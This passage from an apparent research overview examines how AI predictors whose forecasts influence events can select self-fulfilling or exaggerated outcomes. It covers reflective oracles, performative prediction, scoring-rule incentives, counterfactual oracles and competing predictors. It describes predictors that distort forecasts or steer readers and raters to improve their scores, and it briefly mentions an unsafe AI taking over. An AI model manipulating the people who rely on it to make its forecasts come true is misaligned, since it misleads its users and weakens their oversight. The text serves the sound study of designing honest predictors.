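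Developers could approximate the tree one level at a time. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described training a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, such as looking up flight prices or travel restrictions. The person then uses that model to work on a larger question, and a second model learns to imitate the whole team. Each round of training adds a level. A commenter on Christiano's post defined HCH as the limit of this sequence, which nobody can reach because it would take infinitely many rounds.

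Even a finite tree could be very large. Another commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day to think and could send ten queries to the level below. If everyone used all their queries, the tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but no chain of reasoning from bottom to top could contain more than ten days of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", if people could also pass along references to earlier work. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

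The base case also determines whether HCH has a single solution. The same commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes any human who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives this answer, every copy is correctly imitating Hugh, so the answer is a fixed point. Christiano agreed that if the questions don't eventually reach ones Hugh can answer alone, HCH has many solutions, even when Hugh's behaviour is completely specified. He thought designers would have to work to rule out bad ones rather than expect a method to find the right one automatically.

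A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* suggested a similar rule, under which simulated researchers could simulate other researchers to investigate sub-questions, but never to solve the whole alignment problem. The recursion would then end, giving what the reader called an Earth-scale HCH. Jermyn preferred a simulated world without the hardware to run HCH. He feared that people in a world with that hardware would fail to restrict access to computing power, and that somebody else's unsafe AI would take over.

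Another difficulty with the rule is that a predictor has to forecast what researchers would actually ask, whereas Hugh's designers can choose his habits. Nothing in the original proposal makes the researchers' questions get smaller, and someone who asks in 2028 for the next five years of research is asking as large a question as the one asked in 2026.

Treutlein proposed ordering the models instead of the questions. Developers would train a first group of models, group 0, only on text written by humans, and each later group only on the outputs of earlier groups. Any chain of dependence between models would then end at group 0, so every model would have a uniquely determined distribution to learn, even if the groups were very similar.

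A unique target need not be a fixed point. If researchers in the crowding case always read the previous group's forecasts, successive groups would learn 0.2, then 0.8, then 0.2 again, and each forecast would become wrong when researchers acted on it. A commenter also objected that the problem returns when a user asks a model to simulate itself. The ordering controls what a model learns from, but a forecast of the next five years depends on who will use that model after training.

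### Consistent answers through randomness

Computer scientists face the same regress when two programs try to predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If they could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would have chosen differently. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

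*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this problem with an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs may be unable to settle. This oracle takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the two are equal. M can consult the oracle, including about M.

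The random answers prevent a contradiction. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, where the rules allow a random answer. This is the crowding case again, except that the oracle goes straight to the fixed point that the chain of simulations kept overshooting.

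Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for every such program at once. They consider lists that give a probability for every oracle answer and every program output. For each list, they define a set of acceptable successors, which respect the rules about "yes" and "no" and follow one step of each program's computation. A general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some list is among its own acceptable successors, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

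The proof depends on the freedom to answer at random. A response map that gives 1 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0 for any other forecast has no fixed point, because its graph jumps across the diagonal at 0.5 without touching it. Random answers allow every value between 0 and 1 at the jump, which fills the gap with a vertical line that the diagonal must cross.

Consistency alone does not determine the oracle's answer. If the contrary program is changed to output 1 when the oracle answers "yes" and 0 when it answers "no", an oracle is consistent if it always answers "yes", always answers "no", or tosses a fair coin. These correspond to the fixed points of the agreement case, at 1, 0 and 0.5.

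The same thing happens in games. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. For each Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. If a game has many equilibria, the theorem doesn't show which is more likely.

### Agents that predict themselves

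*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this mathematics to learning agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such an agent treats itself as part of the world. If other agents are forming expectations about it, it has to predict those too.

Meulemans and colleagues describe an idealised agent that consults a predictor called a reflective universal inductor. This predictor considers every program, within certain limits, that could be generating the agent's history, and in the standard version it gives more weight to programs with shorter descriptions. The programs may contain agents that consult the same predictor. An oracle supplies the predictor's own probabilities to those programs, so the predictor and the oracle depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent pair exists for every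 initial weighting in a broad class. They do not know whether this pair is unique, so several inductors might fit the same weighting.

A reflective oracle has to assign an output probability even to a program that runs forever without producing an output, and that probability can be arbitrary. The newer inductor avoids this problem by leaving the probability unassigned, but it limits how often a program can query the oracle for each bit of output, so agents built this way can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

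Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the inductor's predictions converge on the truth, with probability 1, in every world of the kind it considers. This is stronger than consistency alone, because the agent eventually learns how the others in its particular world behave. But the result describes what happens as the history grows without limit. A model asked for the first five-year forecast of a field that has begun to rely on such forecasts has no comparable record to learn from.

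None of these objects is an algorithm that someone could run to get the exact answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, also from 2025, concerns objects that a program can approach through successive guesses without ever being able to determine how close it is. The paper's existence proof uses a simplified version of the 2015 argument, in which each call to the oracle is a coin toss whose probabilities come from Kakutani's theorem.

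Real language models never get stuck in the regress. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on agents that predict one another returns a prediction without explicitly simulating the agents. If the prediction is poor, the model can reason in writing about who expects what, down to a chosen depth. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to level-k reasoning in economics, in which a player assumes that the others think a fixed number of steps ahead. Although the extra reasoning adds no new information about the world, the added computation can bring an imperfect predictor closer to the ideal one.

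That benefit depends on the response map. Each extra step of reasoning would improve the forecast in the adoption case but reverse it in the crowding case, where a model that reasoned for longer would be no more accurate than one that stopped early.

A proof that a fixed point exists therefore doesn't show which one a model would output, whether a chain of simulations would lead to it, or whether training would produce a model that looks for one. It also doesn't guarantee that the answer is useful. The universal answer that brainwashes Hugh is consistent, for example. In the crowding case, the only consistent forecast is a coin toss, which doesn't help researchers guess where their colleagues will go.

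## Why simple and predictable outcomes may be favoured

When several forecasts would each come true once people had read them, consistency alone doesn't determine which one a predictor will give. According to much of the early writing, the predictor will probably favour a simple or predictable outcome. "Simple" and "predictable" cover three different properties here, each associated with a different way of choosing a forecast.

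### Three meanings of "simple"

An outcome may be simple because it takes little information to describe. Jose uses the word this way in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, with a time-travel device borrowed from the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Someone who wants to discover a password expects a note from their future self, and resolves to alter the note before sending it back if the password on it is wrong. A wrong password then leads to a contradiction, because the note they send would differ from the one they received. The right password is consistent, but so is a note that reads "Do not mess with time" if it frightens them into sending back the same words.

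Jose's simplest world is the consistent one that takes the fewest bits to reach from ours. An outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so for a predictor, a simple outcome is one that was likely beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that the password is eight random lower-case letters and the warning has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. Getting the password by chance takes about 38 bits and the warning takes about 20, so the warning is about 200,000 times more likely.

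An outcome may also be simple in the sense that it leaves little uncertainty, which entropy measures. For a yes-or-no event, entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and highest, at 0.693 nats, when the probability is 0.5. Most of the mathematics for the argument comes from *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022), where this is the relevant sense of "simple".

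The third meaning is stability: near a stable fixed point, a slightly wrong forecast leads back towards the right one.

An outcome can have one of these properties without the others. In the crowding case, the only consistent forecast is 0.5, which is as short to describe as any forecast but leaves the most uncertainty. A particular thousand-digit number that is certain to appear has no entropy but a long description. Certainty doesn't guarantee stability either. Suppose researchers sample two forecasts and adopt a method only if both describe success, so that f(q) = q². A forecast of 1 is consistent and leaves no uncertainty, but the slope there is 2, so a forecast of 0.99 falls to about 0.28 after seven rounds.

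Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor whose only objective is the accuracy of its current answer has an incentive to find a fixed point "that is both stable and likely", and conclude that it may predict highly predictable worlds. This conclusion requires low entropy as well as stability. The adoption case has a stable fixed point at 0.667, but the entropy there is 0.637, so the outcome is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss.

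### The argument for selection

The argument has four premises:

1. More than one forecast would come true if people read it.
2. The predictor, or the process that produced it, selects among those forecasts.
3. Selection by expected score favours the forecasts that leave the least uncertainty.
4. The selected outcome need not be one that people want.

How people respond determines whether more than one forecast can match the behaviour it produces, making it a fixed point of the response map. If the absolute slope of that map never exceeds some constant less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point. There is also only one when each reader sees a single sample, unless everyone does what the forecast describes. Several fixed points require a response that amplifies differences, as in the agreement case.

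Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank run as an example. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response map is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all consistent. The newspaper could correctly announce that the bank is probably safe or that it is probably about to fail.

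A predictor could choose among such forecasts in several ways. Sampling from its prior and keeping only consistent answers would favour Jose's kind of simplicity, and repeatedly revising its forecast would favour stability. Only a predictor that compared the scores it would get from different forecasts would favour low entropy for its own sake.

### What a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule scores a forecast based on what happened. It is strictly proper if a forecaster with a fixed belief gets the best expected score only by reporting that belief. The log loss used to train language models is strictly proper, and so is squared error, (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

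This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Chan (2022) dropped the assumption in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and found that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

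At a fixed point, the forecast matches the true probability of the outcome, so the expected log loss equals the outcome's entropy. In the agreement case, this loss is 0 at the fixed points 0 and 1, and 0.693 at 0.5. A predictor that minimised its expected loss would avoid the 0.5 forecast, but its loss would be the same whether the new method was certain to fail or certain to succeed.

Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld prove more generally that, under any symmetric rule (one that treats "yes" and "no" alike), the fixed point with the lower entropy always scores better. Rules that aren't symmetric can favour one of the outcomes. One example is squared error with a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens. This rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't affect the event can't affect the bonus, but it gives a forecaster who can affect the event a reason to make it happen. A consistent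 forecast of q has an expected score of q², so the fixed points of the agreement case score 0, 0.25 and 1, and adoption scores highest.

Even a predictor with just one fixed point has a reason to leave it. In the adoption case, f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q and the only consistent forecast is 0.667. The expected squared error has two parts:

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

A forecaster's expected loss has two parts. The first comes from error in the predicted probability. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can reduce by pushing the event's actual probability towards 0 or 1.

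| Announced probability | Actual probability | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of uncertainty | Total squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| 0.82 | 0.728 | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.206 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.200 | infinite |

Announcing that adoption is certain gives the lowest squared error, although the true probability is then 0.8. The inaccuracy adds 0.04 to the error, but the exaggeration also makes the event more predictable, which removes 0.062. Under log loss, the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty, so the best forecast is about 0.82, which is still 9 percentage points too high.

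The best-scoring forecast is therefore not a fixed point under either rule. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld explain why by comparing the forecaster to a trader who already holds many contracts that pay out if an event happens. The trader may buy one more at a small loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of all the others.

Their result holds for every strictly proper rule. For any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response map that has that point as its only fixed point and for which a different forecast scores better. For smooth response maps drawn at random from a wide class, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. Exceptions require a coincidence, as in the crowding case, where 0.5 is the best forecast under both squared error and log loss because a small change in the event's probability there makes no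 difference to its predictability.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people respond. Under squared error, the best forecast (unless it is 0 or 1) satisfies

q − f(q) = slope × (q − 0.5).

The error is at most half the slope, so a forecaster with little influence has little to gain by exaggerating. With a slope of 0.4, the limit is 20 percentage points, which the adoption case reaches. Under log loss, the worst error is about a fifth of the slope.

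These results are for one yes-or-no question. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly chosen linear response maps. In 948 completed runs, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. Because the maps were toy examples, this figure is better evidence of how common the problem is than of how large it would be for real forecasts.

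A better scoring rule helps only when there are two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can then bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one, provided there is a known limit on the slope. But the penalty for errors under such a rule varies enormously, and might be almost zero near 0.5 and huge near 0.67. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so changing its loss function wouldn't solve the problem.

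### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation system that forecasts a fast journey along a quiet road. If the system sends everyone leaving a concert down that road, the road becomes congested and the forecast becomes wrong.

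A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, with that data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. In the adoption case with squared error, a forecast of 0.667 is stable because it leads to an actual probability of 0.667, and no other forecast does better at that probability. The optimal forecast is 1, because its loss of 0.200 is the lowest any forecast achieves after people have reacted to it. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

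Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss, which makes sense for a bank that wants few errors in its lending decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable forecast because a person who acts on a forecast needs it to be true. A forecaster that lowers its loss by changing the world has optimised something its user didn't ask for.

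The optimal forecast is also much harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can check whether a model is stable by looking at the data it produces, but to check whether it is optimal, one must know how the world would respond to every alternative. A predictor could learn this by trying many forecasts and observing the results, or by modelling people's reactions in detail. The argument that a predictor would seek the most predictable outcome therefore depends on it having far more than the ability to make accurate forecasts.

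### Training on text that already exists

The main objection to the argument is that training on existing text doesn't reward a language model for making the world more predictable. When a model predicts the next word of an old newspaper article, its prediction can't change the article. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay written mostly with GPT-4, calls such training "consequence-blind", meaning that it takes no account of the effects of the model's own predictions.

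The essay distinguishes steering a text towards something easier to predict from two ways that language models look ahead. First, predicting a chess move requires thinking about the replies to it. Second, training rewards a model for doing work at one word that will help it several words later. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model begins to retrieve facts about the tower, although the next word is probably just "is". Both improve predictions of a fixed text without influencing what the text says.

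A reader of the essay gave a toy example of the difference. Suppose a document begins with either 0 or 1. After a 0, the next symbol is always 0, while after a 1, the next symbol follows a complicated pattern. A model that could choose the first symbol would make the second easier to predict by choosing 0. In training, however, the document supplies the first symbol. If half the documents begin with 0 and the model gives 0 a probability of 0.9, its average log loss on the first symbol is 1.204, compared with 0.693 at a probability of 0.5. The second symbol gets no easier to predict, so training pushes the probability back to 0.5.

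The objection still holds if the model influences its training data, as long as developers train it by ordinary gradient descent. Each training step changes the forecast q in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the outcome y that occurred. For squared error, that direction depends on 2(q − y), which averages 2(q − f(q)). In the adoption case, this average is zero at q = 0.667, so training tends to settle there. It doesn't move on towards 1 because the training step ignores the effect of q on f(q). Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome, a term taken from the software instruction that makes a training step treat a quantity as constant.

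They model the process as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses a forecast to fit the current belief about the world, and the other updates the belief to fit the forecast. The game has an equilibrium only at a fixed point. If there are several, the one the predictor reaches depends on the starting values and the details of the procedure, and entropy does not affect the result. In the bank-run example, such a predictor might settle on 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it began.

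This objection seems right about pretraining, and it removes the main reason to expect a language model to prefer low entropy. But it covers only what training rewards, and in a new situation a model may do something that training never rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues reply that training on historical text doesn't penalise a model for considering its own influence either, because the text contains no case in which a prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. The text does contain people reasoning about the effects of forecasts, including their own, so a model that learns to imitate such reasoning might apply it to itself. The essay on myopia adds that its argument partly fails when models train on text that other models have influenced.

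The reply leaves open what the model would do with its knowledge. A model that has learned to make its forecast match its beliefs, and knows that people will read the forecast, has a reason to look for one that stays true after they read it. It would need some further habit or goal to give up accuracy in order to make the event more certain. The lack of a penalty is therefore a better reason to expect fixed points than to expect the most predictable ones.

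### Other routes to selection

Some kinds of training do reward influence. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, would again favour the optimal forecast over the stable one. These methods try different forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more frequent. In the adoption case, forecasts near 1 score best after people have reacted, so the method would reinforce them without any model of why they worked. A search over training settings could have the same effect if developers kept the settings that produced the lowest total loss. Both require scoring forecasts on events they could have affected, so reinforcement learning on questions about last year's elections wouldn't reward influence.

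The method for choosing an output can also favour predictable text, even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a document mentions material A with probability 0.6 and material B with probability 0.4. Ten different continuations are equally likely after A, but only one is possible after B. Each document about A then has probability 0.06, while the one about B has probability 0.4. Software that searches for the most probable document will choose B, although A is more likely. Sampling one word at a time would instead produce A 60 per cent of the time, as it should. A system that reasons informally could make the same mistake as the search if it treats the difficulty of predicting what follows A as evidence against A.

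Selection can also come from the people who use the forecasts. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, is a story about an all-purpose prediction machine and the worry that it would make self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski called the story an informal substitute for more technical thoughts that were harder to write down.

A machine built only to match records of people's behaviour could still make that behaviour more predictable. Suppose someone eats soup for lunch on 60 per cent of days and a sandwich on the rest. Each morning the machine suggests the likelier lunch, soup. The person takes the suggestion half the time and otherwise follows their old habit, so they now eat soup on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent of days. A machine that learns from these new records gives soup a higher probability, and if that makes the person more willing to follow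 the suggestion, their lunches become more regular still.

If the machine modelled this process, it might forecast the regular behaviour from the start. The shift towards regularity would then happen in its calculations rather than over months of lunches. This kind of selection favours predictions that work well as suggestions. It can occur without a score-maximising machine, provided people keep asking for predictions and often follow them.

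### Predictors that reason about their copies

If a predictor chooses forecasts for their scores, its choice also depends on what it counts as an effect of choosing, and decision theories differ on this. An agent following causal decision theory picks the action whose causal consequences it expects to be best, and treats anything the action can't cause as already settled. An agent following functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and picks the output that would be best given that every system running the same procedure will produce it too.

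Suppose developers give a predictor the question from the adoption case and seal its answer so that nobody reads it, while an exact copy answers the same question for the researchers. The first predictor's objective is to minimise squared error.

A causal predictor treats the copy's answer as settled. If it expects the copy to announce 1, it gives adoption a probability of 0.8 and answers 0.8. But the copy reasons the same way, so it wouldn't have announced 1. The only answer that neither would change given the other's is 0.667. A functional predictor reasons that researchers will read the same number from the copy as it writes itself, so it compares the results of both giving each number and picks 1. The causal predictor gives the stable forecast and the functional predictor gives the optimal one, although the predictor's sealed answer affects nothing in either case.

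Treutlein and Hudson draw a similar connection, but use evidential decision theory instead of functional decision theory. An evidential agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world, including news about what its copies have done. In the sealed-answer example, it would agree with the functional predictor.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that this reasoning extends beyond exact copies. Even in a simulated world where the model doesn't exist, other models with similar training may make similar predictions. A predictor that treats their outputs as tied to its own could choose forecasts that are self-fulfilling for all of them. This would also undermine attempts to avoid the loop by asking only about the past.

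Causal reasoning stops a predictor from exploiting its influence through copies, but not its influence through readers. If the causal predictor's own answer goes to the researchers, it causes their reaction, so the lowest squared error again comes from announcing 1. Hubinger and colleagues and the essay on myopia both mention a stricter version, lonely causal decision theory, in which an agent assumes that its action can't affect other agents' decisions. A predictor that reasoned this way would ignore its influence through both readers and copies.

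Nobody knows how to choose which of these theories a trained model follows. Hubinger and colleagues think that controlling this would be extremely difficult, and they doubt that decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions. A model that has only learned to continue text may not make choices in the sense these theories assume. The argument about copies applies only to a model that pursues a good score, recognises which other systems resemble it, and acts as if it also decides their outputs, and training on existing text doesn't directly reward any of these behaviours.

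### Predictable outcomes and good ones

The selected outcome may be a bad one, because a score measures how well a forecast matched events and not whether anyone wanted them. In the bank-run example, the consistent forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same log loss, 0.325. If the predictor can also give inaccurate forecasts, it gets its lowest squared error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability about 0.95. The best forecast on the safe side, about 0.03, has a squared error of 0.078. Log loss also favours predicting the run. Both scores do so only because of the shape of the response map, which lets an alarming forecast push the probability closer to 1 than a reassuring one can push it towards 0.

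Hubinger and colleagues claim more broadly that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, and they observe that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. But a predictor gains only from certainty about what it has to predict. One that forecasts next year's research papers could do well without harming researchers if they all copied its forecast. A predictor is also limited by how much influence it has. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld acknowledge that a single yes-or-no forecast may not change the world much, but add that influence could build up over many predictions or over one prediction with many possible outcomes.

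Predictability can reduce log loss more for long documents than for single events. For one yes-or-no event, it can reduce a perfect forecaster's expected log loss by at most 0.693 nats. If a paper has 5,000 tokens with an average entropy of 2 nats each, even a perfect forecaster has an expected log loss of 10,000. A forecast that led researchers to write something formulaic, with an average entropy of 0.2 nats per token, would reduce that to 1,000. The figures for the paper are invented, but they suggest that the pressure towards predictable outcomes would be stronger for forecasts of whole bodies of research than for the single probabilities in the proofs.

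Human readers can filter out outcomes that they recognise as bad and have the power to prevent. If researchers saw a forecast in which their plan led to disaster, they would drop the plan. The forecast would then be false, so it wouldn't be a fixed point. This filtering removes outcomes by changing the response map itself.

Hubinger and colleagues reply that the constraint applies only to how an outcome looks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 predictable futures are good, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and mistakenly approve 5 per cent of the bad ones. They then approve 9 good futures and about 50 bad ones, so an approved future has only a 15 per cent chance of being good. If the predictor chooses among the approved futures by predictability, its choice does not favour the good ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect people to be especially poor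 judges of the distant future, because it is likely to be complicated and unfamiliar.

Recognising a bad outcome may not be enough to prevent it, either. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a share price will fall. Shareholders as a group would be better off if everyone ignored the forecast, but each does better by selling before the others, so they all sell and the price falls.

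## Predictors that disregard their own influence

Training on old text doesn't reward a model for changing the world, but it also doesn't determine what the model will do once people act on its forecasts. Researchers have proposed several designs to control this. Many aim for consequence-blindness, meaning that the effects of giving an answer play no part in which answer the predictor gives. A fully consequence-blind predictor would have to disregard at least four channels of influence:

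1. People read the answer and act on it.
2. Another model works out what the answer will be, and people act on that model's output.
3. Copies of the predictor, or models with similar training, give similar answers elsewhere, and people act on those.
4. The answer changes which questions people ask next, perhaps towards ones that are easier to get right.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses AI systems that only answer questions. It distinguishes an answer's causal effects, such as a reader's reaction, from its other connections to the world, such as a copy of the system giving the same answer. The essay concludes that a system blind to both would be ideal for safety, but that this blindness is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train a model to have it.

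### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An AI that only answers questions is often called an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody acts on its answer. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The oracle writes a forecast, and software stores it out of sight.
2. A random device triggers an erasure with some small probability, say 1 per cent.
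3. After an erasure, nobody sees the forecast. The operators wait for the outcome and score the forecast against it.
4. Without an erasure, people read the forecast and use it, and the oracle gets a score of zero whatever happens.

The oracle writes its forecast before the random device runs, so only the erased cases can affect its expected score. In those cases, the forecast can't influence the outcome, so a strictly proper scoring rule rewards accuracy as usual.

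In the adoption case, the probability of adoption is 0.2 without a forecast and 0.4 + 0.4q after a forecast of q. The table compares the expected squared error of three forecasts under each way of scoring.

| Forecast | Scored after people read it | Scored only after an erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.160 |
| 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

Erasure reverses the order, so the exaggerated forecast of 1 is now the worst and 0.2 is the best. But 0.2 is correct only when the forecast is erased. In the other 99 per cent of cases people read it, and the probability of adoption rises to 0.48.

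Armstrong and O'Rorke found the same pattern in a simulation with 26 companies. When the forecast was erased, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When people read it, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the oracle's prediction. For a company that would make 6 after an erasure, the oracle learned to predict 6, but if people read that forecast, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle's error fell towards zero in the erased cases but not in the others, however long it trained.

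Whether it matters that a predictor disregards its own influence depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. They need to know what will go wrong if nobody is warned, which is what a counterfactual oracle predicts. A forecast of next year's research under the same rule would describe the field as it would be without the forecast, which is useful mainly as a baseline.

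*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two linked copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy, and its reward depends only on the other. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the actual world.

At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, operators get only one scored answer for every hundred questions, and they would have to keep a five-year forecast sealed for five years to score it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model of the world that the system uses to work out its answer. Operators then never have to discard an answer, but the result depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer.

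Erasure stops readers from affecting the score. It also stops follow-up questions from affecting it, but only if the oracle treats each score separately. An oracle that tried to raise its total score could use the answers people do read to lead them towards easier questions. Each erasure also hides only one answer, so researchers who put a thousand questions to a model in a year would still have read the other 999. Erasure doesn't deal with copies either. The predictor with a sealed answer in the previous section was in the same position as an oracle whose answer is erased, yet under functional decision theory it still exaggerated, because its copy's answer reached the researchers.

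### Forecasts for choosing between actions

People often want forecasts to help them choose an action. They could ask what would happen under each option, which makes their reaction to the forecast part of the question. This creates a problem, because they can observe only the result of the action they take.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A good outcome has probability 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. The decision maker picks whichever action has the better forecast, then scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to A and has an expected score of −0.693. A forecaster that falsely gives A a probability of 0.2 leads the decision maker to B, where an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.562. The lie raises the expected score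 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule for scoring a single forecaster can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders bet on what would follow from each possible action. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that traders have an incentive to be honest if every action has some chance of being taken and the scoring corrects for how likely each one was. Suppose the decision maker takes A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. The rare scores for B are then multiplied by 100. The forecaster's expected total is the sum of its expected scores for A and B regardless of the two probabilities, so it gains nothing by changing them. An honest forecaster has an expected total of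 −1.255, and the lie about A lowers it to −1.479.

A counterfactual oracle is similar, but it is scored only when the decision maker ignores its forecast. Both designs require the decision maker to carry out whatever option the random device selects, even an unattractive one. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Very small probabilities also require a lot of training data.

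### Existing text and human ratings

Ordinary language-model training is somewhat like a long series of erasures, because the prediction being scored can't have affected a text that already exists. This is true even if the text's author used an earlier answer from the same model, as long as training scores only the new prediction.

A model trained on old text only partly resembles a counterfactual oracle, because the oracle is scored on live questions and can't tell which of its answers will be scored. The model never faced a live question in training, and it may be able to tell from a date or a news report that it is facing one now.

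In reinforcement learning from human ratings, by contrast, raters have to read an answer before they can score it, so the reward comes entirely from the answer's effect on a reader. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this selects for outputs that steer people rather than inform them. A rater may prefer a forecast that confirms their plan to an accurate one that doesn't. This rewards the model for influencing the rater's opinion, but not necessarily for influencing the forecast event. A model would learn to influence events more directly if developers rewarded it for how accurate its published forecasts turned out to be.

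### Predictors that compete

Hudson's solution keeps conditional forecasts but removes the need to take bad actions at random. Two or more predictors each forecast what would follow from every action. After the decision maker has acted and seen the result, each predictor receives

its own score − the average score of the other predictors.

The predictors' scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the decision maker towards an easy action, the others' scores rise too, so the gain cancels out.

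The decision maker also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the main theorem, the decision maker is optimistic, judging each action by its most favourable forecast and taking the one that looks best. In the example above, if both predictors falsely give A a probability of 0.2, the decision maker takes B and both score zero. If one of them instead tells the truth about A, the decision maker switches to A. The honest forecast has an expected log score of −0.693 and the false one −0.916, so the honest predictor gains 0.223 and the other loses the same amount. Overstating B also fails, because the decision maker then takes B and the rival that forecast B honestly scores higher.

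Hudson proves that honest reporting by all predictors is a Nash equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist, but in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong because nobody scores them, but no predictor gains by misreporting them. A second theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum. Hudson concludes that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

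The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. They also treat rivals' reports as fixed, which is a problem if the predictors are copies that take each other into account. Two copies that always give the same answer will both score zero, so they gain nothing by steering the decision maker, but they also gain nothing by being accurate.

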